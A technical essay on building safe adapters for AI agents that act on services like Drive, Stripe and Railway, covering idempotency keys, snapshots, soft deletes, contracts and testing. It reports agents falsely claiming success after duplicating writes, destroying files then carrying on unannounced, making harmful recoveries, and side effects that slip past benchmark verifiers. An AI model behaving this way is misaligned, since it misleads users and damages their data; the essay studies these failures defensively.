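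A separate test on AgentDojo measured how much useful work the strictest settings prevented. The approved list contained the exact calls and arguments from the benchmark's reference solutions, and each entry could be used only once. DeepSeek V4 Flash completed 20 of 48 harmless tasks, down from 41 without protection, a loss of 43.8 percentage points. Qwen3 Max completed 25, down from 42, a loss of 35.4 points. Of the 38 failures that occurred only with protection, 33 involved an approved function with arguments that didn't match the list.

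In a later run with looser approvals, which specified argument types and allowed three uses, DeepSeek completed 22 tasks, up from 12, and Qwen completed 26, up from 17. Tong and colleagues present the exact settings as a stress test, not a recommended default. Exact settings would suit remove_document(d), whose only argument is an identifier, much better than an email the agent has to write.

Like Agenra, however, AID-Guard relies on a correct description of each operation's effects. If its maintainers described Drive's files.delete as deleting one file, AID-Guard could send an approved call that deletes a whole folder. Ensuring that the call runs only once would not prevent this.

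### Retries when the outcome is unclear

An API call can still succeed after it returns an error. Box sets a 600-second timeout for deleting a folder and warns that the deletion will still complete after the caller has received an HTTP 503 error. An adapter that treated the error as final would report to the user that the deletion had failed while Box was still deleting the folder.

For charges and emails, the greater danger is sending the request again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this in six simulated services with deliberate faults. The agents had instructions to perform every action exactly once. The table gives the share of runs in which they duplicated a write.

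| What happened to the first request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the response never arrived | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the service reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| It took effect some time after the timeout | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 75% |

After a timeout, the stronger models usually checked the service's data and repeated the write only if the change was missing. This works only if the original request has finished. If the network delivers a request twice, the agent sees an ordinary success and has no reason to check.

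Li proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests unless there is a known limit on the delay. Suppose the original request either never runs or runs after a delay δ. To guarantee that the task is completed if the request never runs, the agent must resend it by some time T. If δ is longer than T plus the time new data takes to become visible, the agent sees the same evidence in both cases, so it also resends when the original is merely late, and the write happens twice.

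An idempotency key, which is an identifier sent with a write, avoids this. The service performs at most one write for each key and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li made every write accept a key, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a late write produced a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried.

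When delays varied widely, a policy of waiting an hour before checking produced exactly one write in 84% of runs and took about 50 minutes per run. Keys that the software attached automatically raised that to 94% and took about a minute and a half per run.

An adapter should therefore create the key itself and, as Jarmak recommends, save it before the first attempt. Some models don't reliably reuse a key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna on retries after a timeout. The model reused the valid key in all 40 decisions when no other key was shown, but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt also contained an invalid key labelled "Candidate recovery key". Two related models made no such mistakes.

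The adapter still has to decide what to do if the agent requests the same action again. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents whose code had failed after making some of its changes. In a small trial, having the model supply identifiers for its operations did not detectably reduce harm, because the model gave a repeated operation a new identifier. They also considered deriving the identifier from a call's content. This would have matched every harmful write in 14 to 18 of 30 harmful recoveries, but in 30 episodes it would also have matched writes that the task required. For example, an agent may need to put a product back in a cart that it has emptied.

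*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) adds a time period to a key derived from content. This would allow an identical rent payment next month instead of blocking it as a duplicate, but a retry just after the period ends would get a new key and could pay the rent twice. A language that gives every intended payment its own invoice number avoids both problems.

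Keys prevent a second effect, but they don't establish whether the first one happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected faults into a system that used keys and recorded its actions but did not look up outcomes after a crash. The system produced no duplicates, but it could not resolve any of the 100 cases in which it had crashed after the write took effect. An adapter therefore also needs to look up the outcome and return a result such as "unknown" when the lookup fails. It shouldn't leave this to the agent, since agents in Li's study reported success in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

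### Comparing the state before and after

Once a call has finished, the adapter can check what changed. *Agents on a LEASH* (Michelson, Bibal and Minton, 2026) describes a web agent that screens papers submitted to a journal. The paper's framework, LEASH, runs a check before and after each small action. For example, the agent confirms that the page has a username field before entering a username, and afterwards confirms that the field contains the right name. If a check fails, the agent stops without undoing anything.

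The agent made 91 screening decisions in its first two weeks, and human reviewers agreed with about 90% of them. But the later check covers only the expected result. After the agent clicks "Login", it checks that the button has gone, which wouldn't reveal any other change the click made. Michelson and colleagues acknowledge that measuring safety from side effects is still an open problem, partly because one task can involve hundreds of interactions.

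An adapter can extend this check to neighbouring objects. It takes a snapshot of everything it can read that the call might affect, runs the call, takes another snapshot and computes the difference D. It then tests whether

R(a, s) ⊆ D ⊆ P(a, s).

For remove_document(d), the snapshots might cover the document, the other items in its folder and their sharing lists. D should contain the document's move to the trash. If the inventory has also disappeared, the test fails. A colleague may have removed the inventory at the same moment, though, so the adapter should report an unexpected change without attributing it to its own call.

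Trofimov and Novikov used database snapshots in a similar way to study recoveries. Of the 143 partial failures they could evaluate, 30 led to a harmful recovery. Twenty of these recoveries repeated an effect, four destroyed existing data, and six made a wrong new change, such as ordering a product the user had not asked for. Across a wider set of cases, a rule that looked just for repeated calls caught 75% of duplications but only 41% of all harm.

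Their snapshots also missed some changes. An early version skipped large tables and so missed every change to the shopping carts. They initially labelled seven other episodes harmless because the writes had gone to tables the snapshots didn't cover. An adapter's D is likewise limited to what the provider lets it read.

A comparison after the call cannot prevent a permanent deletion, an email or the exposure of a private document, and it may miss a cascade that is still running. Its main benefit is that the adapter can stop before the next call. In a script that deletes hundreds of objects one by one, a check after each deletion could limit the loss to the first object.

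### Restoration, compensation and apology

People use "undo" for remedies that leave very different effects behind.

| Original effect | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A file moves to the trash | Restoration: move it back | Little, if nobody needed the file in the meantime |
| A customer pays twice | Compensation: refund one payment | Two transactions, and a period without the money |
| An email reaches the wrong person | Apology: send another email | The recipient has the message |

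Restoration returns the affected state to what it was. Compensation adds a new effect that offsets part of the original one. An apology changes only what people know or feel about the original effect. None of these removes that effect from E(a, s). Li follows the same rule when counting duplicates, where "a refunded double charge was still charged".

Compensation is also a write, and it can go wrong. If the adapter doesn't know which of two charges succeeded, it may refund the only valid one. An action's promise should therefore specify which remedy is available, since "can be undone" could mean any of the three.

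In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. These agents ran commands directly, without an action language. Among the 207 reports with actual damage or a demonstrated attack, the harmful operation was a write in 44%, a deletion in 39% and a leak of secrets in 17%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was at least partly unrecoverable, 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% was easy to reverse.

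In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. In another 21%, it apologised. People are more likely to report serious losses, so these figures don't indicate how often agents damage files.

Zhong and colleagues propose making the filesystem responsible for undo. Their system, YoloFS, sits between the agent and the real files:

- **Staging** keeps the agent's changes separate from the originals. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, but they reach the original files only when the user reviews and accepts them.
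- **Snapshots** record the state after each command. The agent can inspect what a command changed and return to an earlier state.
- **Progressive permission** asks the user before sensitive accesses, such as reading a secret key, because no snapshot can reverse a disclosure.

With YoloFS, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using YoloFS needed less input from users and succeeded 99% of the time, the same rate as without it.

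The design depends on controlling every path to the files, which an adapter's author can't do with an online service. Some providers offer a partial equivalent, such as saving an email as a draft for the user to send. For most other actions, the nearest substitute is a soft delete.

### Soft deletes and what users see

After its 2022 outage, Atlassian reviewed its major delete operations and reduced the number of internal services allowed to perform them. It then announced Site Delayed Deletion, which, according to Atlassian, suspends a site for 14 days before deleting it, shows administrators the status and lets them request restoration. The company also planned quarterly recovery exercises, including one in which teams would restore many synthetic sites after a simulated deletion.

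With soft deletion, Atlassian wouldn't have to rebuild each site from backups after a mistaken deletion. Customers would still be offline, though, because users can't open a suspended site. An adapter's author therefore shouldn't describe a soft delete as harmless just because the data survives.

After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour recovery window to the API, as its *Changelog #0288* confirms. But the API's response could now appear to contradict the list of volumes.

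In the Railway forum thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported that the command-line tool printed "deleted" and the API returned "true", yet the volume was still listed. Meirelon concluded that the deletion had failed and tried several other methods, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service. Railway's support bot replied that the volume was in its 48-hour retention window. Meirelon accepted this and suggested that the success message mention the window, which would have ended the investigation at the first attempt instead of the fifth.

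In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (August 2026), alfer-svg described the same misunderstanding after trying six ways to delete a volume. The user then asked Railway's staff to remove it and warned them not to touch a similarly named volume that held live data. Repeating the delete call did no harm here, but trying more forceful methods near a live database could have.

An adapter that checked only whether the volume had disappeared would make the same mistake. An adapter has to distinguish between volumes that are active, queued for deletion and gone. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), another user's list of volumes included a "Deletes on" date, which an adapter may be able to use to identify queued volumes.

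In the same thread, the user tried to recover a deleted volume by attaching it to a service. The tool reported success, but the data remained inaccessible. Railway's bot explained that a volume in this state is effectively frozen and that the correct way to recover it is a link emailed to the workspace's administrators. An agent without access to those emails may therefore be unable to reverse its own deletion.

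In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on the free plan reported that a volume queued for deletion still counted towards a resource limit and prevented a new deployment. An action described as freeing up space would misstate its effect for those 48 hours, even though the deletion had been accepted. For a volume like alfer-svg's, the adapter should return "queued for deletion on 18 August; an administrator can cancel using the emailed link" and not retry the deletion.

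## Testing and proving that an adapter keeps its promise

Comparing snapshots after a real call reveals a semantic gap only after it has affected the user. An adapter's author can look for gaps earlier by reading the code, running it in a test account, and proving what follows from a model of the provider. Of these, only testing can show what the provider will do, and only for the states the author tried.

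### Comparing the code with its description

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, built DCIChecker, a program that looks for mismatches between an MCP tool's description and its code. They call a tool inconsistent if

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim.

Φ is the tool's function and Ψ is the set of its effects. The subscripts distinguish what the description claims from what the code does. The condition on Ψ is close to the definition of a semantic gap, but it has no term for the provider's state.

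DCIChecker collects the function that runs when an agent calls the tool, the project's own helper functions up to three levels down, and a list of sensitive operations such as file deletions and network requests. It then gives the tool's description and the code to a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with two prompts, one for checking whether they are consistent and the other for checking whether they are inconsistent. If the answers conflict, the model receives both explanations and makes a final decision.

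Shi and colleagues checked 400 of the results by hand and compared this method with each prompt on its own.

| Prompts used | Flagged tools that were inconsistent | Inconsistent tools found |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it consistent?" | 96% | 47% |
| "Is it inconsistent?" | 79% | 100% |
| Both, with a final decision | 96% | 97% |

When the model had to confirm that a tool was fine, it missed more than half of the bad tools. An author who uses a model to review an adapter should therefore ask the model to find a violation.

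The 97% is probably too high for tools in general, because DCIChecker had flagged half of the 400 sampled tools. In the full study, it flagged only 11% of the tools with usable descriptions (1,907 of 17,030). Five of the 200 unflagged tools in the sample were inconsistent. At that rate, DCIChecker missed about 380 inconsistent tools in the full study and found roughly 83% of them.

Most of the flagged tools had descriptions that didn't match their function, often because the description included a feature that didn't exist. Undeclared side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of them, or about 470 tools. One tool was described as requiring the user's approval before sending an order to an exchange, but its code submitted the order immediately. Another was described as converting PDFs locally, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service.

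DCIChecker analyzes code without running it, and it can't trace what happens to a request on the server. Network requests made up nearly half (3,606 of 7,562) of the sensitive operations it listed. An adapter for deleting a Stripe customer could therefore pass, because its code doesn't show that Stripe also cancels the customer's subscriptions.

### Thirty-two starting states for one action

To find out what the provider does, the author has to run the adapter against it. Suppose the author of remove_document lists five hazards, each either present or absent:

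- **Folder.** The item is a folder instead of a document.
- **Link.** The identifier d belongs to a shortcut that leads to the item.
- **Shared parent.** Other people can open the folder that contains the item.
- **Dependent object.** Something else relies on the item, such as a slide with a chart linked to a spreadsheet.
- **Active automation.** A rule emails the team whenever someone trashes a file.

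These give 2⁵ = 32 starting states. The author tests each one as follows:

1. Create the state in a fresh test account, with a few unrelated files nearby and a test mailbox for everyone involved.
2. Take a snapshot of every file, permission and setting that an administrator's credential can read.
3. Request remove_document(d) through the real adapter.
4. Wait for delayed changes, take a second snapshot, and collect any emails and web requests that have arrived.
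5. Compare the difference with the promised effects and with the result the adapter returned.

Only the test program uses the administrator's credential, so the adapter keeps its narrower one. Repeating the procedure without step 3 identifies the changes that would have happened anyway.

| What d identifies | States | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A document | 8 | The document is in the trash and nothing else has changed |
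| A folder | 8 | The adapter refuses and nothing has changed |
| A shortcut to a document | 8 | The adapter refuses and nothing has changed |
| A shortcut to a folder | 8 | The adapter refuses and nothing has changed |

The nine-line adapter should pass in the 24 states where it has to refuse, because it checks the item's type. It should fail in at least four of the others. In those four, d is a document and the automation is active, so trashing d sends an email that the promise doesn't allow. The author then has to widen the promise or make the adapter detect the automation.

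Testing one hazard at a time would need only six states, but it would miss faults that require two hazards together. For example, a later version of the adapter might accept shortcuts. It would first reject folders, then replace any shortcut with its target, and then trash the target. It would handle both a folder and a shortcut to a document correctly. But a shortcut to a folder would get past the folder check, and the adapter would trash the whole folder.

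Ten hazards would produce 1,024 states. If that is too many, the author can choose a smaller set in which every pair of hazards appears in all four combinations. Six well-chosen states are enough for ten hazards, although they can miss faults that occur only when three hazards are present at once.

The author can test the tests by breaking the adapter on purpose, which is called mutation testing. Replacing the trash update with files.delete should cause failures in all eight states where d is a document. Removing the line that refuses documents already in the trash would change none of the 32 results, because no state starts with the document in the trash. The author can then add that starting condition as a sixth hazard.

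AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, provides a precedent for these comparisons. Its tests compare the apps' data before and after each task, checking for the changes the task requires and for any it doesn't allow. The tests can read all of the data because the apps are simulated, but no real provider would permit that. Even with this access, a test's rules about allowed changes can be too loose. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) concerns side effects that get past the automatic checks in AppWorld and a second benchmark.

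### Effects a test account cannot reproduce

Some effects take too long to appear in a test. UniSuper's private cloud worked for a year before the blank parameter caused its deletion, and a ten-minute test can't confirm that a document stays restorable for 30 days. Other effects depend on size. For example, a test group of three people doesn't have a second page in its member list. The adapter's author can create a large group, but can't easily imitate a company with thousands of workflows written by people who have since left.

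A provider's test mode may also leave out the effects that matter most. No money moves in Stripe's test mode, so a test can check that a refund appears in the records but not how the customer's bank handles it. A test mailbox can show that the provider sends an email, but not how an outside company's software reacts to it.

Testing an adapter on an account with no automations provides no evidence about how it behaves on accounts that have them. The promise has to mention any effect that the author can't test and the adapter can't detect in advance.

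### Contracts for actions

A test covers one starting state, while a contract specifies what must hold before and after the action in every state. For remove_document it could be:

- **Before:** d identifies a document that the user owns and that isn't in the trash.
- **After:** d is in the trash, the user can restore it for 30 days, and nothing else has changed apart from routine log entries.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attaches contracts of this form to the tools of AI agents. It keeps a store of trusted facts and checks a tool's precondition against the store before each call. After the call, it checks the result against the postcondition and adds it to the store only if the result passes.

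GPT-5.2 agents using ToolGate completed an average of 57.0% of the tasks in three areas of MCP-Universe, a benchmark with realistic tools. The average fell to 52.5% without the preconditions, 46.2% without the postconditions, and 37.6% without either. On MCP-Universe, ToolGate rejected 17.6% of calls before they ran, most often because the agent had invented a value, and another 11.8% after they ran, mostly because the result was empty.

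These contracts make agents more reliable, but they wouldn't reveal most semantic gaps, because the postcondition checks the returned result, not the provider's data. Stripe's "deleted: true" would satisfy a reasonable postcondition for deleting a customer, whatever happened to the subscriptions. Discarding a bad result also doesn't undo the call. A rule against empty results would reject Drive's empty response to a successful files.delete and leave the deleted document in the store. An adapter's postcondition should therefore check data freshly read from the provider.

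*Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) uses language models to write the contracts, inferring them from a tool's name, description, argument format, documentation and execution traces, which record the state before and after a call. Each contract lists the facts a tool needs, the facts it produces and how risky it is. A filter then uses the contracts to show an agent only the tool it needs next.

On 102 tasks, agents succeeded 98% of the time with inferred contracts and 99% with the benchmark's own reference contracts, compared with 77.5% when they could see all 100 tools. With contracts that Claude Opus 4.8 inferred from documentation alone, the filter showed the correct next tool in 84.1% of steps. Adding traces raised this to 100%. For instance, several models inferred from the documentation that a calendar search produced a list of events, but the next step needed the identifier of one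 event. The traces corrected this mistake.

Babu and Iyer used synthetic tools with simulated execution, and mostly successful traces, so a rare effect could be missing from both the traces and the contract. Their measure of success is also too loose for testing an adapter, because the filter still works perfectly when a contract omits an effect that no later step needs, even though that effect could be the loss of a folder.

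A promise written from traces can also include the adapter's mistakes. If an adapter trashes whole folders, its traces will show this, and a model that infers a contract from them may list it as an intended effect. The adapter would then satisfy its contract by definition. Inferred contracts are more useful for checking a promise the author has already written. The author has a model infer a contract from the traces, then investigates any effect that is missing from the promise.

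### What a proof establishes

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which an agent must prove that each tool call respects an agreement. In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most €2,000, may send a passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated 7 or higher. With every call, it supplies a proof that these limits will hold whatever the response is. A program called the Airlock runs the call only after checking that the proof is correct.

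Ciliberto and colleagues' main theorem is that the agreed limits hold at every moment until the contract closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests. This includes malicious agents, because the Airlock checks the agent's proof rather than relying on its intentions. The researchers have also checked their own proofs in Lean.

The theorem depends on a model of the states that a call to each tool may pass through. The model must cover every state the real call can reach, including temporary states and changes that other people make during the call. The paper calls this condition "coverage". Two more conditions connect the system's records to the world. "Fidelity" requires the records to keep describing the world correctly, and "adequacy" requires limits on the records to be enough to protect what the parties care about.

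Suppose the system writes every payment instruction in a protected register before sending it, because the provider may charge the account before its reply arrives. A proof about this code can establish that the register contains every instruction sent, provided that nobody else can alter the register or use the credentials. If the maximum amounts in the register add up to €1,800, the family's loss is limited to that total only if the provider also never charges more than an instruction allows, which no proof about the register can establish.

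The same separation applies to an adapter. Let M(a, s) be the set of effects that the author's model predicts when action a runs in state s. Two conditions together rule out a semantic gap:

E(a, s) ⊆ M(a, s) and M(a, s) ⊆ P(a, s).

The condition on the right compares two things the author has written down, so it can be proved for every state. The condition on the left compares the real provider with a description of it. Tests and documentation can support this condition, but proving it requires access to the provider's code and settings. If the description omits the emails that an automation sends, the automation will still send them even if the proof for remove_document is correct.

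An author can make the left condition easier to satisfy by predicting more effects. At the extreme, a model that allows trashing a document to change anything covers whatever the provider does, but it fails the right condition for any useful promise.

Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording whether the parties prove each assumption, rely on someone's commitment to it, take measures to reduce the risk, or accept the risk. For remove_document, the author could prove from the code that the adapter sends only one update. The 30-day period is Google's commitment, regular tests reduce the risk of unexpected changes to neighbouring files, and the customer might accept the risk of a new automation. A reviewer could then see that only one of these four assumptions has been proved.

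The system still needs a practical trial to measure how often agents can find the required proofs in time and how much useful work they would complete. Ciliberto and colleagues leave both questions open.

### When the provider changes

Suppose a provider's delete call has an optional "permanent" parameter that defaults to "false". An adapter that omits it moves documents to the trash and passes all its tests. If the provider then changes the default to "true", the adapter will permanently delete documents, even though its code, its contract and the proof about its model haven't changed.

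Three measures can help, and they deal with different changes.

| Measure | Changes it deals with | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Those the provider makes only in new versions | Those the provider makes in every version |
| Scheduled retesting | Those that appear in the test account | Calls made before the next test; customers' own rules |
| Runtime alarm | Those that appear in the customer's account | The first harmful call; anything the adapter can't read |

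Version pinning means continuing to use a chosen version of an API or software library. It would protect the adapter from the change of default if the provider kept the old behaviour for the old version. It wouldn't have helped with Drive's stricter rule on inherited permissions, which Google applied to every app. Pinning a library keeps only the code on the adapter's side of the connection unchanged.

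In *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software*, Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh (2026) examined 407 reported bugs related to MCP and found that 49 involved the packages a server depends on. About eight of these came from changes that broke existing code, and in about six the developers had pinned a version to avoid a new fault. Such breakages are usually obvious because the server stops working, but a changed default may produce no error. The simplest protection against changed defaults is to set every parameter explicitly.

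Scheduled retesting repeats the 32 tests, perhaps every night. Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) recommend in *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* that tools be tested at deployment and periodically afterwards, with attention to details such as parameters, filters and pages of results. The interval between tests limits the damage from an undetected change. If an adapter removes 200 documents a day and the provider changes its behaviour at a random moment, a nightly test will detect the change after 12 hours on average, by which time about 100 removals will have gone wrong. The delay is longer if the provider introduces the change gradually and reaches the test account last.

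Effects that take days or weeks to appear need an ongoing test. The adapter's author can trash one test document every day and check daily that those trashed in the past 29 days can still be restored. If Google shortened the retention period for trashed documents to seven days, the check would fail within about a week of the change. Without the check, the author might first learn of the change from a user who had lost a document.

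A runtime alarm stops the adapter when snapshots taken before and after a real call show an unexpected effect. It is the only one of the three that can detect a rule in a particular customer's account. For remove_document, the adapter's author should run the tests nightly and let the alarm disable the action until someone investigates. Pinning the API version is worth adding where the provider supports it, but providers eventually retire old versions, and the adapter then has to pass its tests against a newer one.

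### Adapters written by AI

Much of this work is tedious, which is a good reason to give it to a language model. A model can read every page of an API's documentation, write the adapter and its contract, and build all 32 starting states. Shi and colleagues used one to compare 17,030 tools with their descriptions, which would have taken human reviewers months. If models make thorough testing easy, an author has less reason to skip the check for shortcuts or the test for a second page of members.

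The same misunderstanding can appear in an adapter's code, description and tests. Suppose a model writes an adapter that calls Drive's files.delete, on the mistaken assumption that this moves a file to the trash. It describes the action as "moves the document to the trash" and tests the adapter with a simulated version of Drive in which files.delete does exactly that. The tests pass despite the error, and a second copy of the model may well miss it in review.

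Suppose the code, the description and the tests each have a 10% chance of missing a particular effect. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If one wrong belief causes all the mistakes, the chance is 10%, a hundred times higher.

Using several models reduces this problem only if they make different mistakes. In Babu and Iyer's calendar example, several models drew the same wrong conclusion from the same documentation, and a record of the tool running corrected it. Running the 32 tests on a real Drive account would likewise provide evidence that doesn't come from the model. It would expose the mistake about files.delete immediately, because the document would not be in the trash.

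However, testing in a real account doesn't expose a hazard that the test leaves out. If a model writes the test without accounting for the fact that deleting a volume can delete its backups, it may create a test volume with no backup, and the test will pass. Full snapshots help catch unexpected effects only on things that exist in the account. The list of hazards should therefore come partly from outside the model, for example from past incidents at other providers.

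Studies of existing wrappers give some evidence of which mistakes to expect, although they don't compare AI-written code with human-written code. Singh and colleagues audited ToolUniverse, a system that connects AI agents to scientific databases. They looked for silent failures, in which a call appears to succeed but returns an incomplete or misleading result without the agent or user knowing. They confirmed 91 failures in 198 test cases covering 15 databases. Of these, 52 arose in the databases' APIs and 25 in the wrappers, which play the same role as adapters. An AI agent had proposed the test cases based on suspected faults, so 91 out of 198 isn't an estimate of how often ordinary calls fail.

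Most of the failures involved missing information rather than unwanted changes. One wrapper for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, dropped the field that shows which submissions contribute to a variant's overall classification. A read-only adapter that omits data like this would be unfaithful but would not have a semantic gap. But when an adapter writes back what it has read, missing data can become an unwanted change. The add_member adapter, for example, read only 10 of 12 names and removed Ines and Tom when it wrote the list back.

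Taraghi and colleagues' collection of MCP bugs is similarly biased towards faults that people notice. It includes 11 authorisation faults, a category that covers tools acting outside their permitted scope, and five cases in which a tool's faulty logic logged a success without producing the intended effect. The numbers are small, but they come from bug reports that developers had closed. Users have little reason to report a tool that does its job and also changes something else, so the collection can't show that such faults are rare.

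AI-written adapters are reasonable if the tests run against the real provider and the model that wrote the code doesn't decide alone what to test. A person should still read the promise and the list of hazards before the adapter gets a credential. Both are much shorter than the code, and a mistake in either can make a faulty adapter pass every test.
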